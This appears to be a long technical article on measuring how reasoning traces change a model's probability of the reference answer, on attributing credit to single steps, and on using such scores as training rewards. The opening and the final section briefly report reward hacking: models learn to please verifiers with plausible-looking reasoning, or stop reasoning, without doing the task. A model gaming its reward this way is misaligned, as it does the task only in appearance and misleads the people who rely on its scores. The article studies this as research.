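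Judges and learned step verifiers also become less reliable when models train against them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how models learn to get high scores from the verifier instead of doing the task. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an evaluator that rewards plausible-looking reasoning trains a model to produce it, regardless of how the model computes its answer, and scoring individual steps does not remove the problem.

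Human raters, like the perplexity measure, can favor explanations that give away the answer. Hase and colleagues collected 902 crowdworker ratings of explanations and found that the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer, though the effect was only about 0.14 to 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Experts can be unreliable judges too. The three researchers' own answers to their 600 examples matched the datasets' labels only 70% to 72% of the time, so they would sometimes have been judging an explanation for an answer they thought was wrong.

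## When the measure and accuracy disagree

A more familiar measure is the accuracy gain, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly when it reasons first minus the share it answers correctly without reasoning. It can disagree with the log-probability gain, which measures only how much more probable the correct answer has become and not whether it is now more probable than the alternatives, as accuracy requires.

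### Large gains that change nothing

Suppose two questions have one-token answers, and a trace changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.55 |
| Probability of the leading wrong answer | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| Log-probability gain | 3.40 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Most probable answer | wrong → wrong | wrong → correct |
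| Chance that a sampled answer is correct | up 29 points | up 10 points |

The gain on Question 1 is 17 times as large as the gain on Question 2, but a model that always gives its most probable answer still gets Question 1 wrong. If the model instead samples its answer from its probabilities, accuracy improves more on Question 1 than on Question 2. The accuracy gain therefore also depends on how the model picks its answer.

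If the correct answer has a probability above one half, no other answer can be more likely. For a one-token answer, this means a perplexity below 2. When the probability is below one half, the correct answer may or may not be the most likely, depending on how the remaining probability is spread across the other answers, which answer perplexity does not measure.

Accuracy gain is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many answers a model gets right only without reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared language models, with and without thinking, as judges of other models' responses. On reasoning items, 16.58% of the judgements were right only with thinking and 1.72% were right only without it, which gives an accuracy gain of 14.9 points.

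The average log-probability gain is a net figure too, and a few confident mistakes can outweigh many moderate improvements.

### When the finer signal helps

On hard questions, a trace may help without measurably raising accuracy. If a trace raises the correct answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the answer's log-likelihood rises by 2.3 nats, but a researcher who samples 32 answers after that trace has only a 3% chance of seeing a correct one. *GeneralThinker* (2026), a training method, adds the reference answer's log-likelihood to its reward because marking answers right or wrong gives a sparse signal.

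Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem in long answers. At a perplexity of 3, a 300-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴³. This is effectively zero after every trace, so the model will never reproduce the answer exactly. But the log-probability is about −330 nats, which a researcher can still compare with −320 after a better trace.

A finer score can also detect an effect with fewer questions. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, traces turn 12 wrong answers into right ones and 6 right answers into wrong ones. The accuracy gain is 6 points with a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be chance. If the log-probability gains on the same questions average 0.3 nats with a standard deviation of 1, their standard error is 0.1, and the average is clearly above zero. A few very large losses would increase the standard deviation and remove this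 advantage.

A rise in the correct answer's probability from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand helps someone ranking traces, but a user who wants one answer will almost certainly get a wrong one either way. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also found that success rates and perplexity don't always improve together during training.

### Several wordings of one answer

The reference answer is usually one of several ways to say the same thing. Probabilities add up to one, so equivalent wordings take probability from each other. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

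"Surface Form Competition" proposes dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:", so that options with rare wording are not at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick a plausible continuation, from 57.6% to 53.5%.

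The log-probability gain already contains a similar division, because it compares the same wording with and without the trace. A wording that is equally rare in both conditions loses nothing. Let C be the total probability of all correct wordings, and s the share of it that goes to the reference wording. With 0 for the score without the trace and 1 for the score with it:

gain = log(C₁ / C₀) + log(s₁ / s₀)

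The first term measures the change in the probability of a correct answer. The second is an error, which is zero only if the trace doesn't change the relative probabilities of the correct wordings.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Sixteen responses from the paper's model contained ten different wordings with much the same meaning, such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Suppose a trace raises the total probability of correct wordings from 0.50 to 0.95, but the share of that probability on a bare "No" falls from 0.80 to 0.10 because the model now usually answers in full sentences. The log ratios of these two changes are 0.64 and −2.08, so the measured gain is −1.44 nats even though the trace helped.

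Competition between wordings often does less harm to accuracy. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about how to submerge oneself in water. "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything outside the listed options. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be the top choice.

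The log-probability gain has no such protection. If the missing 0.10 belongs to "bathtub" and other correct wordings, the score understates the log probability of a correct answer by 0.17 nats, almost as much as the 0.20 nats that changed the answer to Question 2.

Wiegreffe and colleagues reduced the competition by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. With two examples, the competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-trained models. But raising the probability of the listed options did not reliably improve accuracy, and accuracy fell substantially for OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which had no instruction training. A reference answer can therefore become more probable while the model gets worse at choosing between the options.

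### Several good answers, and wrong references

Some questions have several equally good answers that differ in meaning. Four capitals lie on the Danube: Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade. Suppose a model is asked to name one and, without a trace, gives each a probability of 0.22. After each trace, it gives one capital 0.94 and the other three 0.01 each. The chance of a correct answer rises from 88% to 97%.

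If the dataset lists only Vienna, a trace that settles on Vienna gains 1.45 nats, and a trace that settles on any other capital loses 3.09. When the model chooses each capital equally often, traces lose 1.96 nats on average, because three good traces in four get a bad score. Averaging the probabilities over traces before taking the logarithm gives a gain of 0.10 nats, which agrees with the rise in accuracy. This works because a few traces are enough to cover all four capitals, but no practical number would cover all the good ways to continue a novel.

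For open-ended writing, researchers can rate the model's response instead of measuring the perplexity of a reference answer. Jiang and colleagues did this in preparation for OPERA, when they replaced Qwen3-8B's traces with those of three stronger models. Qwen3-8B's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8, depending on which model supplied the traces. However, a language model produces the ratings, so they have the biases that Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

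Wrong reference answers distort both measures, but by different amounts. Suppose traces gain 0.5 nats on each of 98 questions, and two other questions have wrong reference answers. If correct reasoning lowers the probability of each wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.0001, the average gain over all 100 questions falls to 0.35 nats. The same two errors can shift the accuracy gain by at most four percentage points, however confident the model is.

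### Decisive tokens in long answers

In a long answer, most tokens are grammar, stock phrases or details that the model can predict from the question. Suppose a 500-token legal opinion depends on whether a clause "permits" or "forbids" something, and the trace raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.9. If nothing else changes, the answer's total log-probability rises by 2.2 nats, or 0.0044 nats per token, and perplexity falls by about 0.4%.

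Using the total gain avoids dividing by 500, but it does not remove the noise from the other tokens. If each of the other 499 tokens shifts randomly and independently by about 0.1 nats, their sum typically shifts by 2.2 nats. The effect of the decisive word is then no larger than the noise.

Teacher forcing adds to the problem. Once the model has seen "permits" in the reference, it can easily predict any later sentence that follows from it, with or without the trace. If the legal opinion sets out its arguments before its conclusion, those arguments may make even the first "permits" predictable. A good trace then lowers perplexity only a little, because the reference already supplies much of the same information.

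Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, found this kind of dilution when a model revised a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. They ranked 16 outputs for one paragraph by hand, and the plain average over tokens matched their ranking only weakly. In the better trace of one pair, the model identified that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, while in the other it gave up. The average was better for the trace in which it gave up, because the better trace had made the single token "2" less probable.

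They estimate that only about 2% to 3% of the tokens in a typical reference depend noticeably on the trace, and that the share is often below 1% in contract review.

### Giving more weight to key tokens

Their remedy, the Reasoning Reflection Reward (R3), finds these tokens by comparing traces:

1. Sample several traces for one question, and record the probability of every reference token after each trace.
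2. Calculate how much each token's probability varies between traces, as a standard deviation σ.
3. Weight each token in proportion to exp(ωσ), where ω controls how strongly the variable tokens count.
4. Limit each probability to a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.85, so that small changes near either extreme have no effect, and take the weighted average.

Xu and colleagues trained models with R3 and with two plain averages:

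| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical answers | Contract review | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |

The first two columns give the percentage of comparisons won against the untrained model, the third gives an F1 score, and the last gives accuracy. R3 makes the least difference on the financial questions, which have short answers, as one would expect if dilution is the problem. In the other columns, more than half of the improvement over average log-probability comes from averaging probabilities instead of their logarithms.

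The weighting itself looks mild. The standard deviation of a probability cannot exceed 0.5, and Xu and colleagues set ω between 1 and 2, so the most variable token counts at most e (about 2.7) times as much as one whose probability is constant. In a 500-token answer, this would raise the decisive token's share of the total weight from 0.2% to about 0.5%. Either the limits in step 4 produce much of the method's effect, or the software measures variation on a different scale from the published formula.

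The tokens that vary most are also not always the most important. If every sampled trace leads to the same mistake, the decisive token hardly varies and gets little weight, while stylistic tokens may get more if the traces differ in style. A dataset's designers could avoid both problems by marking the decisive words in advance, but this would take extra labor.

R3 still relies on a single reference. Xu and colleagues tested how much the reference's quality matters by replacing human references with ones that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. Their full method, which adds checks on the final answer and filters out uninformative questions, then won 57.4% of comparisons on paragraph revision, down from 63.7%, and 55.1% on medical answers, down from 57.6%. Weaker references reduced the benefit but did not remove it, though the test did not include deliberately false references.

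The R3 paper leaves the use of several references to future work and suggests averaging R3 over them. With a log-probability score, the result depends on how the references are combined. If all four Danube capitals are references, averaging their separate gains still gives −1.96 nats for any trace that settles on one, while adding their probabilities before taking the log gives 0.10. Adding is better when any one of the references would be a correct answer.

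### Giving credit to other answers

Xiao and colleagues use the traces themselves to judge whether an answer in different words agrees with the reference. Their conditional expectation reward (CER) scores an answer a that the model has produced. With y for the reference answer, and the sums running over the sampled traces t:

CER(a) = sum of p(a | x, t) × p(y | x, t) / sum of p(a | x, t)

This is the average probability of the reference answer, with more weight on traces that make the model's own answer probable. Suppose a model writes two traces about quantum physics, with these probabilities:

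| Trace concludes that quantum physics is | "No" (reference) | "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Deterministic | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The full sentence gets a CER of 0.58 because the trace that makes it likely also makes "No" likely. "Yes" gets 0.06. An exact-match test would give both answers zero.

CER can also give credit to wrong answers. On the question of how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3, the correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, and the wrong answer 13 scored 0.313. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to 13 being close to 14. More likely, 13 gets partial credit because it comes from nearly the same working as 14. The multiples run from 63 to 973 in steps of 70, and (973 − 63) / 70 is 13, so a solver who forgets to count the first one gets 13. This partial credit may be useful in training, but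 13 should count as wrong in an accuracy test.

Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models with CER and several other rewards, then averaged accuracy over six tests:

| Reward | 4B model, general questions | 8B model, general questions | 4B model, mathematics | 8B model, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Probability of the reference | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
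| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The column headings give the model's size in billions of parameters and the training data. CER beat the probability of the reference in every column. A rule-based checker did about as well as CER on mathematics, where rules can recognise equivalent answers. All six tests use mathematical or multiple-choice answers, so they do not directly measure whether the models improved on free-form answers.

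CER does not solve the wording problem when measuring the average value of reasoning. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER over the model's answers equals the chance of an exact match. In the quantum example, that is 0.325, although the model gives one of the two correct wordings 48% of the time. CER redistributes credit among the answers to a question without changing the total, so it is useful for ranking them.

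*DARL*, by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), keeps the reference as the main target and adds a small bonus for departing from it. It builds on RLPR, which rewards the average probability of the reference tokens. DARL calculates this average for both the reference and the model's own answer after the same trace. If the model's answer scores lower, but by no more than a tenth of the reference's score, the bonus is 1% of the difference. Huang and colleagues reason that two answers with similar scores after the same trace probably agree.

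That assumption can fail when the trace leaves the model with similar probabilities for the correct answer and a wrong one. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.48 and a wrong one 0.44, the difference is within the limit, so the wrong answer receives the bonus.

To test whether the method widens the range of acceptable wordings, Huang and colleagues had another model reword the reference answers and checked 2,000 of the results by hand. The DARL model gave these rewordings a higher likelihood than the RLPR model did. Its benchmark scores also improved:

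| Model | Six reasoning tests, RLPR → DARL | Seven general tests, RLPR → DARL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 → 51.3 | 37.0 → 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 → 38.2 | 37.0 → 43.5 |

Almost all of Qwen's improvement on the reasoning tests comes from one competition, AIME 2024, where its score rose by 7 points. The gains are much larger on the general tests, which cover logic puzzles, programming and writing. These larger gains are surprising because the bonus can never exceed about a thousandth of the reference's own score. The bonus may still matter when all the traces for a question score almost the same, since the training algorithm rescales the differences within each group. But chance may account for part of the improvement, because the results did not change steadily with the size of the bonus. Average scores on three tests were 59.2 with no bonus, 62.6 with a weight of 1%, 60.2 with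 5% and 61.3 with 10%.

### Where reasoning raises accuracy

Researchers can measure accuracy from the text of the answers alone, so they can compare results across many papers and include closed models. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Reasoning raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

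Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. They also had models write a plan for each problem as a program or a set of logical formulas. Models did better when they worked through the plan step by step than when they answered straight after writing it, and better still when ordinary software carried out the plan. Sprague and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly with carrying out symbolic steps and keeping track of the results.

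These findings describe models from 2024 and earlier, which reasoned because they were prompted to. Later models with extensive training in reasoning also gain on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, another test of factual knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its rate of hallucinated answers also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%, which the accuracy gain alone does not show.

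Looking up a single fact requires no calculation, so Sprague and colleagues' explanation does not cover these gains. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes them mostly to better recall of facts the model has already stored. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of stored facts that models could not state directly, compared with at most 20% of facts they had not stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking helped more with rare facts (20.1 points) than with popular ones (11.3). *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two causes. The extra tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content, and stating related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

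The benefit of reasoning is uneven outside mathematics and factual recall. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that thinking improved fine-grained emotion labelling in 12 of 14 comparisons, but results were mixed on simpler sentiment judgements. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on tests of inferring what people believe and intend. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench but worse in every pairing on ToMATO. The paired models also differ in their training, so the traces may not be the whole cause. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), the benchmark OptimalThinkingBench includes 72 domains where thinking helps little or not at all.

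An accuracy gain near zero can also mean that accuracy had no room to rise. In *SyntaxBench*, Gemma4-31B did equally well with and without thinking on four character-level tasks where it already scored close to the maximum. *SyntaxBench* suggests that the traces contributed nothing relevant to the model's decisions. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a trace could raise the correct answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.95, a log-probability gain of 0.46 nats, without changing the model's top choice.

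## Measuring the contribution of single steps

The log-probability gain is one number for a whole trace, but a few steps may account for all of the gain. To find those steps, a researcher can score the reference answer after each step, or delete steps and see whether the score falls. The two methods often give different results for the same step.

### Splitting the gain between steps

Divide a trace into K steps, and let L(k) be the log probability of the reference answer when it comes straight after the question and the first k steps. L(0) is then the score without the trace, and L(K) is the score with all of it. The gain of a step is the change it brings:

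gain of step k = L(k) − L(k − 1)

When the step gains are added together, every score between L(0) and L(K) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out:

sum of the step gains = L(K) − L(0)

The log-probability gains of the individual steps add up exactly to the gain of the whole trace, wherever the researcher draws the boundaries between steps. Percent improvements in perplexity do not add up in this way.

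Suppose a theatre has 18 rows of 24 seats. It keeps a quarter of the seats for members and sells all but 57 of the rest. The question is how many seats it sold, and the reference answer is 267. The probabilities below are made up, and we treat the answer as a single token.

| Step | Text | Probability of 267 | Step gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.02 | |
| 1 | 18 × 24 = 432 seats. | 0.02 | 0 |
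| 2 | A quarter of 432 is 108, for members. | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| 3 | So it sold 432 − 57 = 375. | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 4 | Wait, members have 108 of those. Only 432 − 108 = 324 were for sale. | 0.60 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 324 − 57 = 267. | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The gains add up to 3.87 nats, which is log(0.96 / 0.02). Step 3 is a mistake, and its gain is negative because it makes the model assign more probability to 375 than to the correct answer. Step 1 has zero gain, although the next three steps all use the number 432. This is because three operations remain after step 1, which is too many for the model to do at once.

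Step 4 looks like the best step by far, but more than half of its gain only recovers what step 3 lost. If the trace had gone straight from step 2 to the correct subtraction, the probability would have risen from 0.10 to 0.60, a gain of 1.79 nats. A trace that makes mistakes and corrects them can therefore contain very large step gains without a larger total gain.

Guo also works with a fixed reference answer after each prefix, but defines a step's gain as the fall in answer entropy. Step 3 would probably count as progress under that definition, because it makes the model more certain of the wrong number. Guo also tracked the cross-entropy of the reference answer, which tended to level off as solutions went on. These curves are averages over many solutions, each rescaled to the same number of steps, so wrong turns at different places largely disappear.

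### Deleting a step

In the removal method, the researcher deletes one step from the complete trace, leaves the later text unchanged, and measures how far the log probability of the reference answer falls. In the theatre example, deleting step 5 lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.60, a loss of 0.47 nats. For the last step, this loss always equals the gain under the prefix method. Deleting any other step would probably change little, because step 5 would still contain the answer. Even step 1 looks dispensable, since step 2 repeats the number 432.

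The two methods differ most when steps overlap or depend on each other. Take a trace of two steps that raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9:

| | Either step is enough | Both steps are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the first step only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with the second step only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Step gains, first and second | 2.20 and 0 | 0 and 2.20 |
| Removal losses, first and second | 0 and 0 | 2.20 and 2.20 |

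The trace gains 2.20 nats whether its two steps overlap or depend on each other. The prefix method credits the full gain to the step that completes the reasoning needed for the answer. The removal method gives two overlapping steps no credit, because either is enough without the other, and gives two dependent steps the full gain each. Removal losses can therefore add up to much less or much more than the total gain.

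The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's contribution over every order of the steps. It would give each step 1.10 nats in both columns. However, it requires scores for traces with steps missing or out of order, and a trace of 20 steps has over a million subsets.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how strongly the steps in real traces overlap. They took correct traces from four reasoning models, deleted one step at a time and checked whether the final answer changed. It changed for only 80 of 8,507 steps on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. With QwQ-32B, one of the four models, the last 5% of a trace was enough to recover the answer every time, presumably because it usually stated the answer. Deleting an earlier step can hardly matter when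 the ending gives the answer away, so these results don't show that 96% or more of the reasoning was unnecessary.

Deleting a step can also exaggerate its importance by making the remaining text incoherent. Cui and colleagues give the example of a class of 40 pupils with 4 absent. Without the step "40 − 4 = 36", the next step multiplies an unexplained 36 by 3/4. They measure the perplexity of the reasoning text, so part of any rise occurs because the 36 is harder to predict. They address this by merging the steps into (40 − 4) × 3/4.

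After each deletion or merger, their algorithm scores all the remaining steps again. This matters for overlapping steps, because once one of a pair has gone, the other becomes necessary. They shortened worked examples on converting numbers between bases from twelve steps to six, and tested how well models solved new problems after reading them:

| Worked examples | GPT-4o mini | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|
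| All twelve steps | 95.8% | 62.4% |
| Six steps, chosen by perplexity, with merging | 96.6% | 49.8% |
| Six steps, chosen by perplexity, deletion only | 93.0% | 44.6% |
| Six steps, chosen at random | 86.4% | 41.8% |

Using perplexity to identify dispensable steps worked better than chance, and merging helped further. The perplexities for GPT-4o mini came from LLaMA3.1-70B because GPT-4o mini's probabilities are not public. However, the table covers steps in examples that a model imitates, and a step that is dispensable in an example can still be necessary in the model's own solution.

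### Replacing a segment

In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) used a model to replace the beginning, middle or end of a trace with new text. They then measured the perplexity of the original answer, without sampling new ones. Perplexity was 1.54 with the original trace. It rose to 1.56 with a new beginning and 1.58 with a new end, but fell to 1.52 with a new middle.

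All three changes are small, at most 2.6%. Replacing a segment may also do less harm than deleting it, since the model may write something equally good in its place. The result is consistent with the middle of a trace being the easiest part to reconstruct, but it does not show that the middle is filler. When Hwang and colleagues had three language models label the steps in one dataset, 54% of the middle steps were labeled deductions, a larger share than at either end. Conclusions made up 30% of the last steps and 2% of the middle ones, so replacing the ending may do harm mainly by removing a statement of the answer.

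Training on traces with their middles removed raised the average score on three tests from 73.5 to 75.2 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 63.9 to 64.5 for Qwen3-8B. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

### Three things to do with a prefix

After any prefix of a trace, a researcher can score the reference answer, force the model to answer at once, or let it continue reasoning and see how often it succeeds. The theatre example might give these results:

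| Prefix ends after | Probability of 267 as the next token | Forced answer | Chance of reaching 267 by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.02 | Wrong | 95% |
| Step 1 | 0.02 | Wrong | 95% |
| Step 2 | 0.10 | Wrong | 95% |
| Step 3 | 0.01 | Wrong | 70% |
| Step 4 | 0.60 | Correct | 99% |
| Step 5 | 0.96 | Correct | 99% |

Step 2 raises the score of the reference answer but doesn't change the other two results. Step 4 determines the forced answer. The last column changes only at the wrong turn in step 3 and at its correction, because the model would nearly always have done the routine arithmetic by itself.

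In the last column, the chance of success before a step equals the average chance after all the steps the model might write next, weighted by how likely it is to write each one, so the average change is exactly zero. This rule does not hold for the first column. A step gets credit in the last column only if it is better than what the model would usually have written at that point, so a necessary calculation that the model always gets right scores zero.

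Conversely, a step can be useful without immediately making the correct answer much more likely. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, mentions the identity n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)², which is the key to a problem from a 1989 competition. Finding it could greatly raise a model's chance of eventually solving the problem. But if the model still cannot do the remaining arithmetic in one go, the probability of the correct number as the very next token may barely change.

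### Forced early answers

Zhai and colleagues ended the model's thinking after each step and asked for a final answer. They define the redundancy of a correct trace as the share of its steps that come after the model first answers correctly. In the theatre example, the model first does so after step 4 of 5, so redundancy is 20%. Across 1,880 correct traces, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough to get a correct answer for at least half of the traces.

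One DeepSeek-R1 trace for a question about the domain of log x² had 86 steps, although the answer could be recovered after the first step. Another, on converting a number between bases, needed all 45 of its steps. Redundancy fell on harder problems, but it still averaged between 46% and 85% at the highest difficulty level of MATH-500.

These figures probably overstate how much the early steps contribute. The study did not test the question alone, so a correct answer after step 1 may not depend on that step. The definition also uses the first correct answer, even if the model would answer wrongly after the next step. In a separate test on MATH-500, prefixes had to cover at least half of a trace before 75% to 85% of the answers were correct. When GPT-4o mini answered from the prefixes in place of the original model, redundancy was only 31% to 60%.

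The model cannot simply stop at the right moment, because it does not have the reference answer. Zhai and colleagues tried ending DeepSeek-R1's traces as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut the word count by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats intermediate results before it finishes.

### Sampled continuations

Bachmann and colleagues estimate the chance of success after a prefix, which they call its potential, by sampling 128 continuations and counting the correct answers. They studied six models on AIME 2024, keeping only correct traces on problems that the model sometimes failed. With each trace cut into 20 chunks, they looked for four patterns:

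| Pattern | Definition | Share of traces, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | A rise of over 40 points in one chunk, before the last two | 36% to 62% |
| Tangent | A fall of at least 30 points, over one or more chunks | 5% to 41% |
| Late spike | A potential below 5% just before the end | 0% to 20% |
| Monotonic | No fall of more than 10 points in one chunk | 15% to 45% |

Progress often came in a few large jumps, some in unexpected places. In one trace, the potential jumped when Qwen2.5-7B got a simple piece of arithmetic right, because it usually failed there after reliably getting through the harder algebra. Late spikes mostly seem to be lucky guesses. For example, one long trace from Qwen3-0.6B ended with the correct answer, 80, and a statement that the reasoning did not support it.

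The low share of monotonic traces is weaker evidence than the insights and tangents. With 128 samples, the difference between two estimates near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, so more than half of traces whose true potential stayed at 50% would still show at least one fall of more than 10 points. Tangents appeared in 40% of traces from Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, and in 18% of traces from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, although Bachmann and colleagues associate tangents with reasoning models.

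They prove that, averaged over correct traces, the potential never falls from one token to the next. This is partly a selection effect, since traces that happen to take helpful steps are more likely to reach the correct answer. They also point out that a stretch where the potential stays flat may contain a long multiplication that the model does reliably but cannot skip.

Sampling takes much more compute than scoring a fixed reference. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, sampling 128 continuations at each of 20 points generates about 13 million tokens, while scoring takes 21 runs of the model and generates none. Sampling also misses changes in very small probabilities because it relies on counting correct answers.

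### Judging importance from the text

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell which steps matter. They sampled 50 continuations after each step and usually counted how many reached the model's original answer, whether or not it was correct. A step that leads the model to its original wrong answer can therefore have a large positive value. Because 50 samples give a noisy estimate, the researchers looked for shifts that lasted across neighbouring steps. They counted a step as consequential if there was at least a 95% chance that it had moved the true probability by more than 10 percentage points.

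Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of the total in Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking switched off. A step's wording may reveal little about its effect. In two steps of one geometry solution, the model writes that it may have made an error. The first had no effect, while the second led it to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

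Language models acting as judges read the responses and were poor at finding the consequential steps. Du and colleagues scored them by how well they ranked these steps above the others. Random ranking scores about 0.02, and noise in the sampling limits even a perfect judge to roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of this limit on the main test set. Judges with special training reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong final answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with correct ones. The gap may be partly because the error in a wrong response is often in the step that states the answer, and that step is easy to spot.

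This does not show that the steps are meaningless. A step's value here depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which is not in the text. A judge might recognize that a calculation is essential to the argument and still score poorly, because the model would have done the same calculation in every continuation. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have a value of zero.

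The same point weakens another of their conclusions, that thinking helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". They infer this from the share of responses in which the model was more likely than not to succeed from the first step onwards, which rose from 24% with thinking off to 61% with it on. But a high chance of success after the first step shows only that the model usually reaches the correct answer if it continues, perhaps after hundreds more steps. To show that it had already solved the problem, they would have to make it answer immediately.

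## What happens when models are trained to maximise the measure

A score that ranks traces can also serve as a reward in training. Rewarding high-scoring traces should teach the model to write reasoning that makes correct answers more predictable, without needing a program or a person to check the model's answers. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026. It worked about as well as rewarding correct answers when the reference answers were short, but when they were long, the models often learned to stop reasoning.

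### The training loop

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a high reward more probable. One round of training on traces goes as follows:

1. Take a question from the dataset and have the model write several traces for it, often between 4 and 32.
2. Put the reference answer after each trace and calculate a reward from the answer's probability.
3. Compare each trace's reward with the average for the group. The difference is the trace's advantage.
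4. Adjust the model's weights so that traces with a positive advantage become more probable and traces with a negative one less probable.

A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives the formula:

advantage of trace i = (reward of trace i − group mean) / group standard deviation

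Suppose a model writes four traces for one question, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.9, 0.3, 0.01 or 0.0001 after them. The reward could be this probability or its logarithm:

| Probability of the reference answer | Advantage if the reward is the probability | Advantage if the reward is the log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
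| 0.0001 | −0.83 | −1.53 |

Both rewards rank the traces in the same order, but they train the model differently. The probability reward reinforces only the best trace and treats the two worst almost alike. The log-probability reward also reinforces the trace that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, and its strongest effect is to discourage the trace that gives that answer a probability near zero.

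### When the no-trace baseline matters

Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.05 without a trace. The log-probability gains of the four traces are then 2.89, 1.79, −1.61 and −6.21 nats. Calculating the gains subtracts the same number from every trace's score, and so from the group mean, which leaves the advantages in the last column unchanged. Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on the trace leaves the average update unchanged.

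Percent improvement also divides by the no-trace perplexity. This changes the scale of the rewards for a question, but GRPO removes that scale when it divides by the standard deviation. In versions of GRPO without this step, the no-trace perplexity affects how strongly each question influences training, but not which of its traces get higher rewards.

Plain subtraction therefore does not train a model to beat its own direct answer. If the no-trace probability were 0.95, all four traces would make the answer less likely, but training would still reinforce the one that gives 0.9.

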